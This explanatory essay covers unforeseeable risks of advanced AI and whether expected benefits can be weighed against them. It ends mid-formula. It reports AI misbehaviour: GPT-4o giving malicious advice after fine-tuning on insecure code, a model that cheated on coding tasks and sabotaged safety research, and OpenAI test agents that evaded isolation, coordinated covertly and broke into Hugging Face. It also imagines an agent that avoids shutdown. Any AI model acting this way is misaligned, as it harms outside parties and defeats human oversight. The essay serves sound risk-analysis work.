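# Unforeseeable risks of advanced AI and whether expected benefits should count against them

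## What it means for a risk to be unforeseeable

Unforeseeable risks of advanced AI are possible harms that the people who decide to build or release an AI system could not have described beforehand in enough detail to assess or prevent them. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems, often called frontier models, which can take on a very wide range of tasks. Developers, investors and governments can name the benefits they expect from these systems, such as faster drug discovery, more efficient factories and better teaching, and can put figures on some of them. Whoever decides on a release must therefore weigh a detailed forecast of benefits against harms they cannot describe in similar detail. People disagree about how much such harms should count, partly because they use "unforeseeable" for several different conditions.

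### The steps of a risk assessment

Most organisations that handle dangerous technology follow some version of the same procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it for AI, based on the international standard ISO 31000. After setting the scope of the assessment, an organisation lists what could go wrong, which engineers call hazard identification. It then estimates how likely and how severe each item is. Next, it judges whether the result is acceptable, usually against a limit that it or a regulator chose in advance. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Finally, the organisation treats the risks it cannot accept, for instance by changing the design or adding safeguards, and assesses them again. *An Overview of the Risk-based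 Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires a similar process of companies that provide high-risk systems, also starting with identifying risks.

Everything after the first step depends on the list. The classic formal statement comes from two engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of lines:

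R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk analysis in these terms. Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing the set to a single number, since multiplying probability by damage makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. Decision makers who want to compare harms with benefits often do so anyway, by calculating p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

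A scenario missing from the table adds nothing to the total, just as if the assessors had given it a probability of zero, except that nobody made that judgement and nobody has to defend it. Suppose a hypothetical release promises 100 units of benefit and the listed harms have an expected total of 5, for a balance of +95. If there is also a one per cent chance of an unlisted harm of 20,000 units, it adds 200 units of expected harm and the true balance is −105, yet the assessment would look as thorough as if that harm did not exist.

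The list of possible outcomes can also leave out benefits, which makes the total too low. But missing benefits differ somewhat from missing harms. People build a system to get certain benefits, so the main ones are on the list from the start and count in full. People can also take up an unplanned benefit when it appears, while some harms can no longer be remedied by the time anyone notices them.

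### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

In everyday speech, people use "risk" for any of this. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) kept "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind one cannot. The book gives a champagne producer as an example of the measurable kind. The producer cannot say which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes an ordinary cost like wages. Fire insurance does the same for losses on buildings. Similarly, the operator of a customer-service model that has handled a million conversations can count how often it promised a refund that the company does not give, and can budget for the next million, so long as the customers and the model stay much the same.

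Under Knightian uncertainty, we know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. The standard AI example is a terrorist who uses an AI system to make a biological weapon. Nearly every developer lists this risk, but as Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) show in *Dark Speculation*, nobody knows what such a weapon would look like, how likely an attack is or how the losses would be distributed. The paper cites a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams played attackers and a language model of that time made little difference to their plans. That result is evidence about one generation of models and does not give a probability for later ones.

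Unawareness goes further, because some possible outcomes are not on the list at all. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness in this deliberately broad sense includes both ideas that nobody has had yet and familiar ones that have slipped someone's mind. Nobody can give a current example, because describing one would put it on the list. But it is easy to say how such outcomes arise in AI. Users of a released model find applications and ways of prompting it that its testers never considered, so the risk assessment does not cover harms from those uses.

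Carpenter and colleagues hold that frontier AI belongs largely in this last condition, and they contrast it with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how serious it is, so they only need to learn how often the drug causes it. The contrast is accurate for now. But they also point out that medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make the harms of drugs countable, so part of AI's difficulty is that the field is young. The rest comes from the generality of the systems, and may remain as the field matures.

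### Why probabilities need a complete list

Giving one outcome a probability of 0.9 means giving all the alternatives together 0.1, which has no clear meaning until someone has said what the alternatives are. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, imagine a roulette player who knows only the European wheel, with pockets for 0 and 1 to 36, and who sits down at an American one, which also has a 00. She gives each number she knows a chance of 1 in 37, when the true figure is 1 in 38, so leaving out one outcome distorts the probabilities of all the others. If she bets on a single number at the usual 35 to 1, she expects to lose 2.7 per cent of her stake on average but actually loses 5.3 per cent. She knows that she can't predict the next result, but she doesn't know that her list of possible results is incomplete. A developer who admits to not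 knowing how people will use a model may be in the same position.

Steele and Stefánsson's main example has more at stake. A conservationist can release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or carry on uprooting the plant by hand. She thinks it 0.9 likely that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.1 likely that it will not, and she works out the expected value of the release:

0.9 × (value of cactus gone) + 0.1 × (value of cactus thriving and money wasted)

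The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the chance that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. Adjusting the 0.9 and the 0.1 can't account for that possibility. Neither can learning from evidence in the standard (Bayesian) way, which only shifts probability among the possibilities already in the table. Someone has to add the missing possibility to the table, and the ranking of the options may then reverse. The moth worked as intended in Australia in the 1920s, but other species introduced there turned out worse.

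The obvious repair, which Kaplan and Garrick suggested, is to add a scenario N + 1, "other", for everything the assessors have not thought of. The emotional question "What about the things that you have not thought of?" then becomes a question about probability, which assessors can address with evidence, such as the fact that nothing of the sort has happened so far. Steele and Stefánsson object that "everything else" is only well defined for someone who can survey all the possibilities, which nobody can. They accept a more modest version, a scenario for what the decision maker suspects she has left out. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build a similar formal model, in which a person has beliefs about how likely she is to discover unknown consequences and attaches a value to them. A triplet needs a damage figure as well as a probability, and in practice the damage is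 harder to estimate because the assessors do not know what the consequences would be.

People also tend to set such a line too low. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report an experiment in which students used a diagram of reasons a car might not start to estimate the share of failures due to each. One group saw six named causes plus "all other problems", to which they gave 7.8 per cent. Another group saw a diagram without three of the six. If they had noticed what was missing, their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about fifteen years of experience did almost as badly. The experimenters could measure the gap because they had the full diagram, which nobody has for a new AI system. The finding is still a reason to doubt that a small allowance for "other" is enough.

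### What "unforeseeable" can refer to

Some harms are unforeseeable only in their timing. No one knows which house will burn tonight, but insurers can still cover house fires because the risk is known and has a usable probability. Such harms do not count as unforeseeable in the sense that matters here.

The scale of a harm is a harder case, because people can know what kind of harm to expect and still prepare for far too little of it. Slovic and colleagues quote research on people living on flood plains, who tended to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they had to worry about. Carpenter and colleagues use the writer Nassim Taleb's term, the Lucretius problem, for this assumption that the worst event in memory is the worst that can occur.

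People can foresee some other harms without foreseeing how they will come about. A developer may have listed a mass-casualty attack as a risk and tested the routes to it that its experts could think of, while an attacker finds another. Defences that block a particular route don't help in that case, but those that act close to the final harm, such as hospitals with spare capacity, still work.

The hardest case is a new kind of harm, one that decision-makers have no concept of. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of early industrialists, who could not have considered a global greenhouse effect because the idea was beyond the science of their time. The only safeguard against such a harm is to keep the whole undertaking small or reversible. A harm is always unforeseeable when its kind is unknown, but when only its path or scale is unknown, it is unforeseeable if people know too little to assess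 it or too little to prevent it.

It also matters who failed to foresee the harm. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the climate played no part in the choice between water and coal, although scientists had discovered the possibility of man-made warming in the previous century. The builders did not foresee a harm that others had. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorts extreme surprises into those unknown to everyone, those that others knew about, and those that the assessors considered but dismissed as too improbable. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the second kind with a man in Los Angeles who would have said there was no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are closer to the third kind. The insurance broker Aon,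 in a report summarised by GARP, an association of risk managers, argues that they were not a complete surprise, because the threat from al-Qaeda was well known.

These cases need different remedies. Asking more people, and listening to them, would have helped with the mailbox and perhaps with the attacks. It does not help with a harm that nobody has thought of, which requires time, limits on exposure, or methods for generating new scenarios. The cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, because people readily construct explanations that make a surprise look predictable, and an organisation that ignored a warning has an incentive to say that nobody could have known.

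### A release decision

Suppose a developer has a stronger model ready. It has tested the model for every danger on its list, which covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and attempts to get round safeguards. No result comes near the level at which the developer would have to add protections or hold the model back. The developer can release the model to everyone now, release it in stages and widen access only as evidence from earlier stages comes in, or wait twelve months.

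The four steps, applied as written, favour releasing now, because the model has passed every test in the table. But clean tests are evidence only about the dangers tested. Ziosi and colleagues note that catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading impression of completeness. They also note that safety cases, the structured arguments that some developers now write to show that a system is safe enough to deploy, cannot rule out unknown risks. Waiting has drawbacks too, because would-be users go without the model for a year while the company's staff may still be using it. Some researchers suspect that rules for such internal use are largely absent.

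The case for going ahead starts from the size of the expected gains and from the fact that no option comes with a complete list of what could happen. Kaplan and Garrick made the argument about nuclear power. In their paraphrase, a critic of a large reactor safety study had said, "I'm not worried about the scenarios you have identified", but about the ones it missed, and would therefore never be satisfied. They accepted the point about risk analysis but rejected the conclusion that the reactors should not be built. The alternatives to building reactors have unlisted scenarios too, so the existence of such scenarios cannot by itself favour one option over another. Applied to the model, the argument is that delay may also have consequences nobody has thought of, that a veto for unlisted harms would rule out every course of action including delay, and that a developer with large expected benefits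 and clean tests needs some positive reason to hold back. On this view, those who are seriously worried should assign a probability to "other" and include it in the calculation.

The opposing view is that benefits cannot be weighed against unforeseeable risks, because nobody can estimate the size of those risks. Carpenter and colleagues write that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when nobody can say what the outcomes are, and Fry argues that some AI technologies present incalculable uncertainties and should not be described as risks. A number for "other" would then reflect the mood of the person who supplied it. Large benefits do not solve this problem, because the possible loss has no known limit. Every option carries some unforeseeable risk, but some may carry more than others. People have used the existing models for some time and have seen many of the ways they go wrong.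 A more capable system that millions of people can use creates possibilities that are mostly or entirely absent while access is narrow.

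## Judging whether advanced AI will cause harms nobody predicted

Whether a more capable system brings more unforeseeable risk than the alternatives is partly a question of fact, but the evidence has to be indirect because nobody can point to a harm that nobody has thought of. Those who expect surprises cite how models pick up abilities and habits in training, the variety of situations in which people use them, the dangers scientists have discovered by accident in the past, and the record of forecasters. Their opponents answer that most famous surprises had early warnings and that many predicted disasters never happened.

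### Abilities that appear without notice

Language models learn by predicting text, and developers can forecast quite accurately how well a larger model will do it. The most widely used formula, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it, is

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. N is the number of the model's adjustable values (parameters), D is the amount of training text, and researchers estimate the other terms from smaller models. The loss falls smoothly as N and D grow, but the model's abilities are much harder to forecast. In 2022 Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which models below a certain size scored about as well as guessing while larger ones did well, and they called such abilities emergent. If a dangerous ability behaves like this, tests on smaller models won't reveal it.

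Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergent abilities might be a mirage produced by the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the grader gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent per step it solves 11 per cent of problems, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. The score seems to jump even though the model's skill grows steadily, and anyone who had been scoring single steps would have expected the jump.

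The reply explains some of the jumps, but others persist however performance is scored. It also helps only people who know which steps to score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 standard tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18. On the other 28, performance jumped, fell, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. Results also depended on details of the set-up. On one test of common sense, scores moved up and down with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may remove some of this irregularity.

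The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used results from thousands of models on six benchmarks to estimate, for each amount of training computation, the score that 98 per cent of models stay below. They then checked the estimates against models released later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models scoring below the estimate was within two percentage points of 98 per cent. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above it. The forecasting was good, but they tested it only within the range of computation that earlier models had already covered. It helps predict how good next year's models of a familiar size will be. A model larger than any before it falls outside the tested range, and the method gives no estimate for an ability that nobody has written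 a benchmark for.

### Habits nobody trained for

A model can also acquire a general disposition that its developers never intended. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated matters. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, found it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o a little further on 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary programming request, such as writing a function that copies a file, with an answer that had a security flaw. Nothing in the examples marked the code as unsafe.

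The model wrote unsafe code, as it had been trained to do. It also told the researchers that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave answers like these 20 per cent of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger group, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". The team had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and became suspicious when this one rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. They first checked it by asking for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. The model might therefore have passed a safety test made up of dangerous requests, because its harmful answers appeared in casual conversation.

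Some evidence suggests that researchers did not expect this result. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, the director of Truthful AI, recalls that his team described the experiment to people without revealing the outcome and asked them to predict it, and they did not expect what happened. Evans calls this "a little survey" and gives no figures, so it's weak evidence, but he also knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. The control experiments make the result harder to dismiss. When the team removed the security flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the team kept the flawed code but had the user in the examples ask for it, say for a class on computer security.

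Later studies differ on how widely the finding holds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained twelve open models twice each. Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. They also suspect that the choice of questions partly explains the 20 per cent figure. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. They conclude that it is an avoidable result of training for too long and should no longer count as an unforeseen risk. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists studies that have since produced the effect in many model families and with other kinds of training, including some with harmless data. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat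 on coding tasks in a realistic training set-up, and then tried to sabotage safety research.

Schreiber and Goldstein are right about today's developers. But to stop at the right moment, a developer has to test for misalignment throughout training, and nobody had a reason to do that for a coding exercise until Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Trying the exercise on a small model first would not have helped much, because the two models that showed the effect in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues can now use a model's internal activity before the extra training to partly predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). In little more than a year, researchers went from not having imagined emergent misalignment to being able to measure it and largely prevent it. This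 gives some support to people who trust the field to cope with surprises, provided that the first instance turns up in a laboratory.

### Uses that testers never tried

Sara Hooker, who leads a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that the maker of a very general model has "only seen a fraction of possible uses". A model's behavior may depend on conditions such as whether it can reach the internet, keeps notes between sessions or has copies running nearby. Just twenty such yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways. Users can also keep training an open-weight model after its release, which makes it different from the one the developer tested.

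Sceptics accept that some uses are untested, but reply that most of these resemble tested ones and that engineers in other fields manage without trying everything. A bridge designer doesn't need to test every arrangement of lorries, because loads add up and the designer can work out which arrangement is worst. There is no comparable theory of which conditions matter for a language model, and the experiment with insecure code suggests that changing one sentence of context can matter a great deal. The argument from untested uses therefore gives a good reason to expect unexpected behaviour, but only actual incidents can show that the behaviour will do serious harm.

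### Dangers latent in nature

Some feared harms would come from what AI helps scientists discover, even if the AI behaves exactly as its makers intended. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) starts from Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in the Pacific in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would stay inert, but in the explosion it produced tritium, which is itself a fuel. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused many deaths, though the number of deaths is disputed.

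The bomb's designers were outstanding scientists with a precise forecast. They knew what kind of harm a bomb does but misjudged its scale. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated a much stranger danger, that a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had correctly ruled it out. But the designers assumed that lithium-7 was inert without checking.

Nielsen expects AI to speed up both useful and dangerous discoveries, because they rest on the same understanding. Learning how a virus evades the immune system helps people design gene therapies, and it would also help someone design a weapon. To reduce this risk, the developers of Evo 2, a biological model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The model does badly when asked to produce human viruses, but its developers warn that further training may undo this protection.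 Defences against a new threat often depend on institutions, which change slowly.

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the extreme version of this worry a name, the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nielsen has in mind cheap and simple "recipes for ruin". If each major discovery has a chance q of being one, the chance of at least one among n discoveries is

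1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the risk per discovery, is one in a million, 10,000 discoveries carry a total risk of about 1 per cent and 100,000 carry about 9.5 per cent. An AI that made research ten times faster would therefore raise the risk over the same period from about 1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. But slower research would eventually make the same discoveries, so speed makes the world more dangerous only if people need calendar time to prepare and AI doesn't speed up defences as much. Nielsen thinks defences will lag.

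The weak point is q, which nobody has measured and which may be zero. Nielsen considers it very likely that superintelligent AI will find such recipes, but admits that people with other backgrounds have quite different intuitions, which a few examples rarely change. Castle Bravo shows that experts can miss a large danger in a field they know well, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many dangers remain or how bad they are.

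### The record of forecasters

If people cannot even predict progress in AI, they seem unlikely to predict its harms. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one such problem in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most.

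Other reviews have found forecasts to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older expert survey about 32 milestones and judged it "just right" overall. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

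The forecasters' overconfidence is more worrying than their average error. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. For a question about how AI would place in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the result. People this sure of their answers to known questions will probably also give too little probability to possibilities nobody has asked about, much as the students and mechanics did with causes missing from their diagram of why a car would not start.

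A bad record on benchmarks is still only indirect evidence about unforeseeable harms, because Todd's forecasters knew what they were forecasting and got the date or the size wrong. Forecasters can also correct such errors, and Todd's own forecasts improved once the trend was clear. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, so AI may soon do better than people here too. But human and AI forecasters both need someone to ask the question. The record matters for release decisions because it shows that a safety plan built around the expected pace of progress may not be ready in time.

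### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lets readers compare what people had feared with what happened. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which made mistakes, so the outline of events is more certain than the details.

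OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data proving it had succeeded. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages there in the names of folders. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one found working passwords for Hugging Face on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and roughly 700 took part in the attack before the company shut them out on 13 July.

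People had warned of much of this in general terms. Anthropic's experiment had shown that models will cheat on tests when they can. According to a summary published by URIBurner, METR had assessed agents inside the leading companies in February and March 2026 and concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. OpenAI also had more specific signs. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the software store, and on 4 July heavy traffic from agents brought the store down. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, moved to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were exchanging messages on the new copy.

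Other parts of the incident seem to have been new. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, so they did not need to steal them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, because they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. An imaginative tester might have foreseen that an agent would steal the answers, but it is hard to see how anyone could have foreseen an attack on an outside company based on a false belief about scoring.

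No one appears to have described in advance how the agents would organise, either. Some assigned work to hundreds of others, and some recruited agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their instructions. METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent could not have managed even with much more time. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed how the agents would act as a group.

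OpenAI could foresee the kind of harm and had already seen part of the path to it, but the motive and the scale were surprises. Whether that makes the attack foreseeable, as California alleges in its suit against OpenAI, depends on how much detail a prediction must include. Defenders did not need to guess the motive, because stricter isolation of the agents would have helped whatever they were after. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether such behaviour emerges suddenly in training, which would show how much warning developers can expect next time.

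### Early warnings and false alarms

People have long ignored signs of harm, which supports the main objection to talk of unforeseeable harm. Nielsen notes that some people warned about asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), though all three are often cited as innovations whose harms nobody foresaw. The warnings got little attention because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to contest. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the effects of asbestos dust in 1898. In the 1920s, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. If most surprises are like this, decision makers need to listen better to warnings and can worry less about harms nobody foresees.

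The objection doesn't fit CFCs well. Manufacturers adopted them around 1930 because they were, by every test of the time, much safer in the home than the toxic gases then used in refrigerators. The chemists Molina and Rowland published their warning about the threat to the ozone layer in 1974. For the four decades before that, there was no warning to heed because the relevant chemistry was unknown.

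Even where a warning existed, it was one of many, and the people deciding at the time could not tell which would come true. Plenty did not, including the warning that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common false alarms are by reviewing 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as needless regulation. They accepted only four as false alarms, among them the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. In most of the others, they judged that the risk was real, that the evidence was still unsettled or that regulators had never acted.

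That is a useful answer to people who think regulators constantly act on risks that aren't real, but it isn't an error rate for warnings. The 88 cases came from critics' lists, so they don't represent all warnings, and the definition of a false alarm excludes unfounded fears that never led to regulation. The figure therefore doesn't imply that 84 out of 88 new warnings about AI will prove sound. Emergent misalignment, for example, turned out to be less universal than the first headlines suggested.

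### How far surprise can be expected

People can expect surprises without knowing what they will be. A software company that has fixed every bug it knows about still keeps staff on hand for the bugs customers will report, and it can estimate roughly how many from its records of earlier releases. AI developers have shorter records, and each new generation of models differs from the last in ways that may matter, so they cannot estimate the number of surprises as Knight's champagne producer could estimate the number of burst bottles. Statistics may still put some limit on what testers have missed. Even so, on the evidence of the last two years, a developer who expects no unlisted behaviour from a substantially stronger model is almost certainly wrong.

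We can infer much less from these cases about how bad the behaviour will be. Researchers found emergent misalignment in an experiment, and the break-in was over within days. A long run of small surprises is compatible with a later catastrophe or with none, so these cases don't prove that disaster is coming. They are not very reassuring either. The attack on Hugging Face had lost most of its force before the company shut the agents out, because a large share of them, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR does not know.

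Surprises are more likely when a model is larger than any before it, when training rewards a score that the model can get by cheating, when many agents share the same systems, and when agents run for days with internet access. Developers can compare options on these points without naming any unlisted harm, which bears on the argument that unlisted scenarios cancel out because every option has them. The comparison does not always favour holding a model back. About 95 per cent of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so delaying a public launch would not have prevented it.

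## Searching for harms that are not yet on the list

A developer that expects surprises can look for some of them before it releases a model. Engineers, insurers and military planners have worked out procedures for this. Each procedure has a different starting point, so each reveals some harms and misses others. They can reveal only harms that someone could think of, or stumble on, with the knowledge of the time, so a workshop in 1930 would not have found the threat that CFCs posed to the ozone layer.

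### Scenarios, failures and categories

In scenario writing, a team picks a few forces that could shape events and combines them in every consistent way. For an energy industry, the forces might be the supply of natural gas (good or bad) and the government's approach (interventionist or hands-off), which gives four possible futures. The team writes a story of how each could come about and then asks what could go wrong in it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that AI developers use forces such as technical breakthroughs, regulation and the open release of models. The method makes a team consider futures it does not expect, and if events start to follow one of the bad stories, the company has a warning. But it gives no guidance on which forces to choose, and the stories will miss any harm that depends on a force the team left out.

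A team can also start from an imagined bad outcome, such as the failure of a plane's tyre, and work back to its causes. It sorts possible causes under headings such as equipment, people, methods and management, then asks "how might that occur?" of each one until the answers stop being useful. The tyre may have failed because it did not match the others, perhaps because someone had replaced an old tyre with a newer version. An AI developer could start with an agent that avoids being shut down, and ask whether it could talk a researcher out of shutting it down, or whether there are moments, such as a change of shift, when nobody is watching.

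If OpenAI had started from "our test agents break into another company", these questions would probably have led to the software store that all its agents shared. The method is good at finding unknown paths to known harms, but it doesn't help find new kinds of harm because the team has to name the outcome first. Koessler and Schuett add that it deals badly with feedback loops, such as competition between AI companies.

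A team can carry out a hazard and operability study without first naming an outcome. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the team takes each feature of a system and asks what would happen if there were none of it, more of it or less of it than the designers intended. OpenAI intended its test agents to exchange no messages, so asking about "more" would have led a team to consider what the agents might do if they could exchange them. The method depends on knowing what the designers intended, which is clear for a pump or a test set-up but much less clear for a general-purpose model.

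Categories can also prompt ideas, especially when a team crosses two sets of them in a table and looks at the empty cells. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of AI catastrophes by technical cause and by the path to disaster, and found combinations nobody had written about. Classifications from other fields can help too, such as one that sorts global catastrophes of every kind by which critical system fails, how the damage spreads and why people do not stop it. Its creators listed only weapons under AI, but Koessler and Schuett use it to derive another possibility, in which the food supply comes to depend entirely on AI systems that people trust too much, and then breaks down.

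Using more than one classification scheme helps, because a harm that is hard to place in one may be obvious in another. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), existing frameworks variously sort AI risks by source, by consequence, by where people use the system and by the kind of governance they require. Still, some combinations of categories contain no harms because they make no sense, and the search can miss a harm that fits none of the categories.

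### Testing without a fixed target

The methods so far depend on what people can imagine, but testing a model can also reveal harms nobody thought of. Most safety tests check for a particular ability, such as writing working attack code. In open-ended testing, testers get the model, tools and time, but no list of harms. They note whatever surprises them, try to reproduce it, and change the conditions to see how far it extends. Betley's team found emergent misalignment in much this way, by following up an odd answer a model gave about itself.

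Human testers are good at noticing odd behaviour. Models can try far more prompts and conditions, but a model trained similarly to the one under test may classify the same odd behaviour as normal. Carpenter and colleagues point out that human testers are limited to the prompts and environments they think of, and that a model may hide what it can do. Many harms also appear only after other companies have built the model into their products, so testing the model alone can't reveal them.

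Outside reviewers help because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. A fraud investigator will ask who could profit from a new system, a question that may not occur to a machine-learning engineer. A developer should ask reviewers to write their own lists before they see the company's, since an existing list steers the discussion. The Delphi technique, which organisations mostly use for forecasts, is similar. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, read one another's anonymised answers, and then revise their own, usually over two to four rounds. The main obstacle is access, because reviewers need to know how the model works and how the company will use it. Koessler and Schuett note that some experts will not sign a confidentiality agreement, and that companies may not trust even those who do with the most sensitive details.

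### The dark speculation proposal

Carpenter and colleagues want to make scenario writing a permanent institution and quantify the results, an approach they call dark speculation. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but that have not happened, and those nobody has imagined yet, which they label *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Events can move from unimagined to imagined and from imagined to observed, but never back. With enough time, people would observe all of them, so the aim is to imagine as many as possible first. The scheme assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that someone records it in enough detail to estimate the losses, which would be hard for real organisations.

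Something similar already exists for terrorism. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, 19 September 2023, at a named street corner in central Atlanta. It scatters radioactive material, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the northeast. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the cost of interrupted business and the claims of workers in the affected area. These details let an insurer work out which of its customers are affected.

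For AI, the proposal is a repeating process split between two separate groups. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes one detailed story of a catastrophe. It passes the story to a community of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, and they estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The underwriters also watch for real events and revise their estimates of those. The agency combines all the figures into a new estimate of the total risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on the next one. People, AI systems or mixed teams can write the stories. Ideally, each story includes a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so that it also suggests a defence.

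### How the loss model works

To turn stories into an estimate, the paper borrows a standard model from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, i = 1, 2, …, N(t)

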